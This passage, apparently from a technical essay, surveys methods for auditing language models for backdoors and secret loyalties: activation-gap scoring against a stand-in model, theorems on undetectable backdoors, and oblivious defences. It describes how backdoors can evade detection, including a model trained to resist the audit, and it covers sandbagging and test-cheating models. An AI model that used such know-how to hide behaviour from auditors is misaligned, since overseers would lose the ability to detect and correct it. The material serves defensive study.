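If no earlier copy exists, an auditor can compare the suspect model with something else. The easiest option is the same model with a safety prompt, which is a system prompt telling it to behave well. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used this option for adversarial decoding.

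To see what this comparison measures, take one token's logit. Let B be its value in an unedited model without the prompt, and P the amount the prompt adds. Let E be what the edit adds without the prompt and E′ what it adds with the prompt. Then

ℓ(suspect) − ℓ(suspect with safety prompt) = (B + E) − (B + P + E′) = (E − E′) − P.

Suppose an edit raises the logit of a company's name by 2. If the safety prompt reduces that increase to 0.5, the edit contributes 1.5 to the difference. If the prompt has no effect on the edit, the edit contributes nothing, just as an edit shared by two checkpoints cancels when they are compared. The term P appears whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. The method can therefore find behaviour that a safety prompt suppresses, but it can't show that the behaviour is new.

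Haselhorst and colleagues make a stand-in from a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the stand-in learns the suspect's normal processing without its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and scores each prompt by the gap that remains:

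s(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(h_standin(x), h_suspect(x))].

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects, with a few chosen to be close to likely triggers, and used the same groups for every suspect model. One of their models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. No group contained that trigger, but the groups about Harry Potter and about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 6.1 and 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so an auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would have a good idea of what to try next.

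They tested eight backdoored models, a model that deliberately underperforms, one that cheats on coding tests, and two Chinese chat models that might censor political topics. Their ranking score is 1 when all the relevant groups come first. The backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest score was for a sleeper agent with a fixed tag as its trigger, probably because almost no prompts are similar in meaning to an arbitrary string. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to resist the method, its backdoor worked less than half the time. They treat that result as preliminary because they tried only one backdoor.

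Some group always ranks first, even for a clean model, and the researchers don't report how often a clean model would mislead an auditor. Two honestly trained chat models also refuse different requests, so gaps on sensitive prompts are expected. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to separate these gaps from tampering, and they warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". The method also depends on the hidden behaviour being rare. If a loyalty affects ordinary conversations, the stand-in learns it from the suspect and the gap disappears.

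The gaps found in Chinese models reveal little about their cause. On politically sensitive questions about China, Qwen2.5 scored 5.0 standard deviations above average and DeepSeek only 0.85. Llama 2's base and chat versions showed no such gap, so it isn't a general effect of chat training. But the researchers don't claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, because other effects of post-training could produce it.

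An auditor can also compare the model with other models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* measures how readily brief training brings out a named behaviour, and applies this test to hidden behaviours that arose naturally in open-weight models. A model that shows the behaviour after unusually little training differs from the others, but it may have been that way since its first release.

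In each case, the auditor measures how far the suspect model departs from a norm the auditor chose, such as the suspect's own behavior under a safety prompt or a public model's activations. A departure can be a good reason to investigate or reject the model, but it isn't evidence that someone changed the model, because none of these norms is an earlier version of it.

### What no test can find

Better scanners may improve on these results, but there are theoretical limits to how far they can go. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, models that answer yes or no. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount. The paper calls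 such a backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

One theorem covers testers who see only a model's answers. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on this assumption. If it holds, any training procedure can be given a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying can detect, even if the tester can also query the original model. Without the backdoor's key, a tester can't feasibly find a single input on which the two models differ, even by reading the backdoored model's weights.

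Comparing outputs with a clean reference can therefore fail completely, but comparing weights would still show a change. The model's hash would differ from the clean copy's, and ΔW would be nonzero. The researchers didn't try to hide this backdoor in the weights. The auditor would know that something had changed and roughly where, but might never trigger the backdoor. If the supplier can't explain the change, the only sensible response is to restore the clean copy.

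The researchers also proved that if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test can detect, even given the architecture, all the weights and the training data. This result applies to a particular type of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. They proved a similar result for another type of one-layer network from a different assumption.

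No earlier checkpoint would help here, because the trainer follows the declared procedure on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even the starting weights can contain this kind of backdoor while looking random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers or verify how the trainer generated them. Choi and colleagues require the seed to come from a hash of the training data for a similar reason.

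These theorems concern backdoors that need a key, so the closest match is a loyalty that a password unlocks. To be undetectable by querying, a model must behave normally on almost all ordinary inputs. A loyalty that regularly affects ordinary conversations can't meet that requirement, although an auditor may still fail to recognize it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based result, someone without the key can find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key does, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. They also describe a 2024 extension to some language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very demanding cryptographic technique, and even the honest models must contain obfuscated programs, so it is far from practical.

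Their own theorem covers networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers can't stretch or shrink differences too much. The key lets its owner take any input and find a distant one with nearly the same output, which could help someone get past a filter. The backdoored and honest models then differ, as probability distributions over all the weights, by at most about

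ε = √(m/n),

ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 10,000, ε is about 0.1. A tester who has to say which of two equally likely kinds of model they have been given would be right at most about 55% of the time. Unlike the 2022 theorems, this limit applies however much computing power the tester has. But finding such pairs of inputs without the key is infeasible only under standard cryptographic assumptions. Today's language models are outside the theorem, since their first layer learns from data.

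### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their idea comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 58, the auditor picks a random number, say 40, and uses P to compute 27 + 40, 58 − 40 and the sum of the two results. P returns 67, 18 and 85 if it makes no errors, which happens about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without the auditor having to learn which inputs P gets wrong.

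They prove that similar methods work for some machine learning models, using only the model's answers. In their example, a tax authority buys a fraud detector whose maker has secretly whitelisted certain people, a backdoor similar to a secret loyalty. Their methods either build a new clean model or compute a clean answer for one case at a time. The result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

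The guarantee holds for any suspect model, but it requires the true answers to be close to a simple kind of function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The same paper also shows that no such method can work without assumptions about the task. A paper by Christiano and others from around the same time treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, and likewise proves that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

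Nobody has shown that good advice or good code has such a simple structure, so these methods don't yet apply to a chatbot. The obvious practical alternative is to fine-tune the suspect model on clean data, but this isn't guaranteed to work. The 2022 paper proved that any network can be converted into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under further gradient descent.

### What an auditor can claim

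The claims an auditor can support depend mostly on the reference. A reference is doubtful if it may contain the same edit as the suspect model.

| Claim | Clean reference | Doubtful reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone or something changed the model | Yes, if the weights differ after both are in the same form | Yes, but only for changes since the two copies diverged | No. Unusual behaviour may always have been there |
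| Where the change is | Yes, down to single weights if there was no other training. A full fine-tune can hide it | Only for later changes | No. The auditor can find which parts a behaviour depends on, but not whether they changed |
| What the change does | Often for a narrow edit, once tests on the model confirm it. Rarely for a small edit inside a large update | The same, but any behaviour the two models share cancels | Sometimes the auditor can find a hidden behaviour, such as a trigger with a fixed reply, but can't attribute it to a change |
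| Who made it, and whether deliberately | Not from the models. This takes access logs and training records | Not from the models | Not from the model |
| The model contains no covert goal edit | Yes, for the edit the reference is known to lack, if the weights are identical. Otherwise no | No, even if the weights are identical | No |
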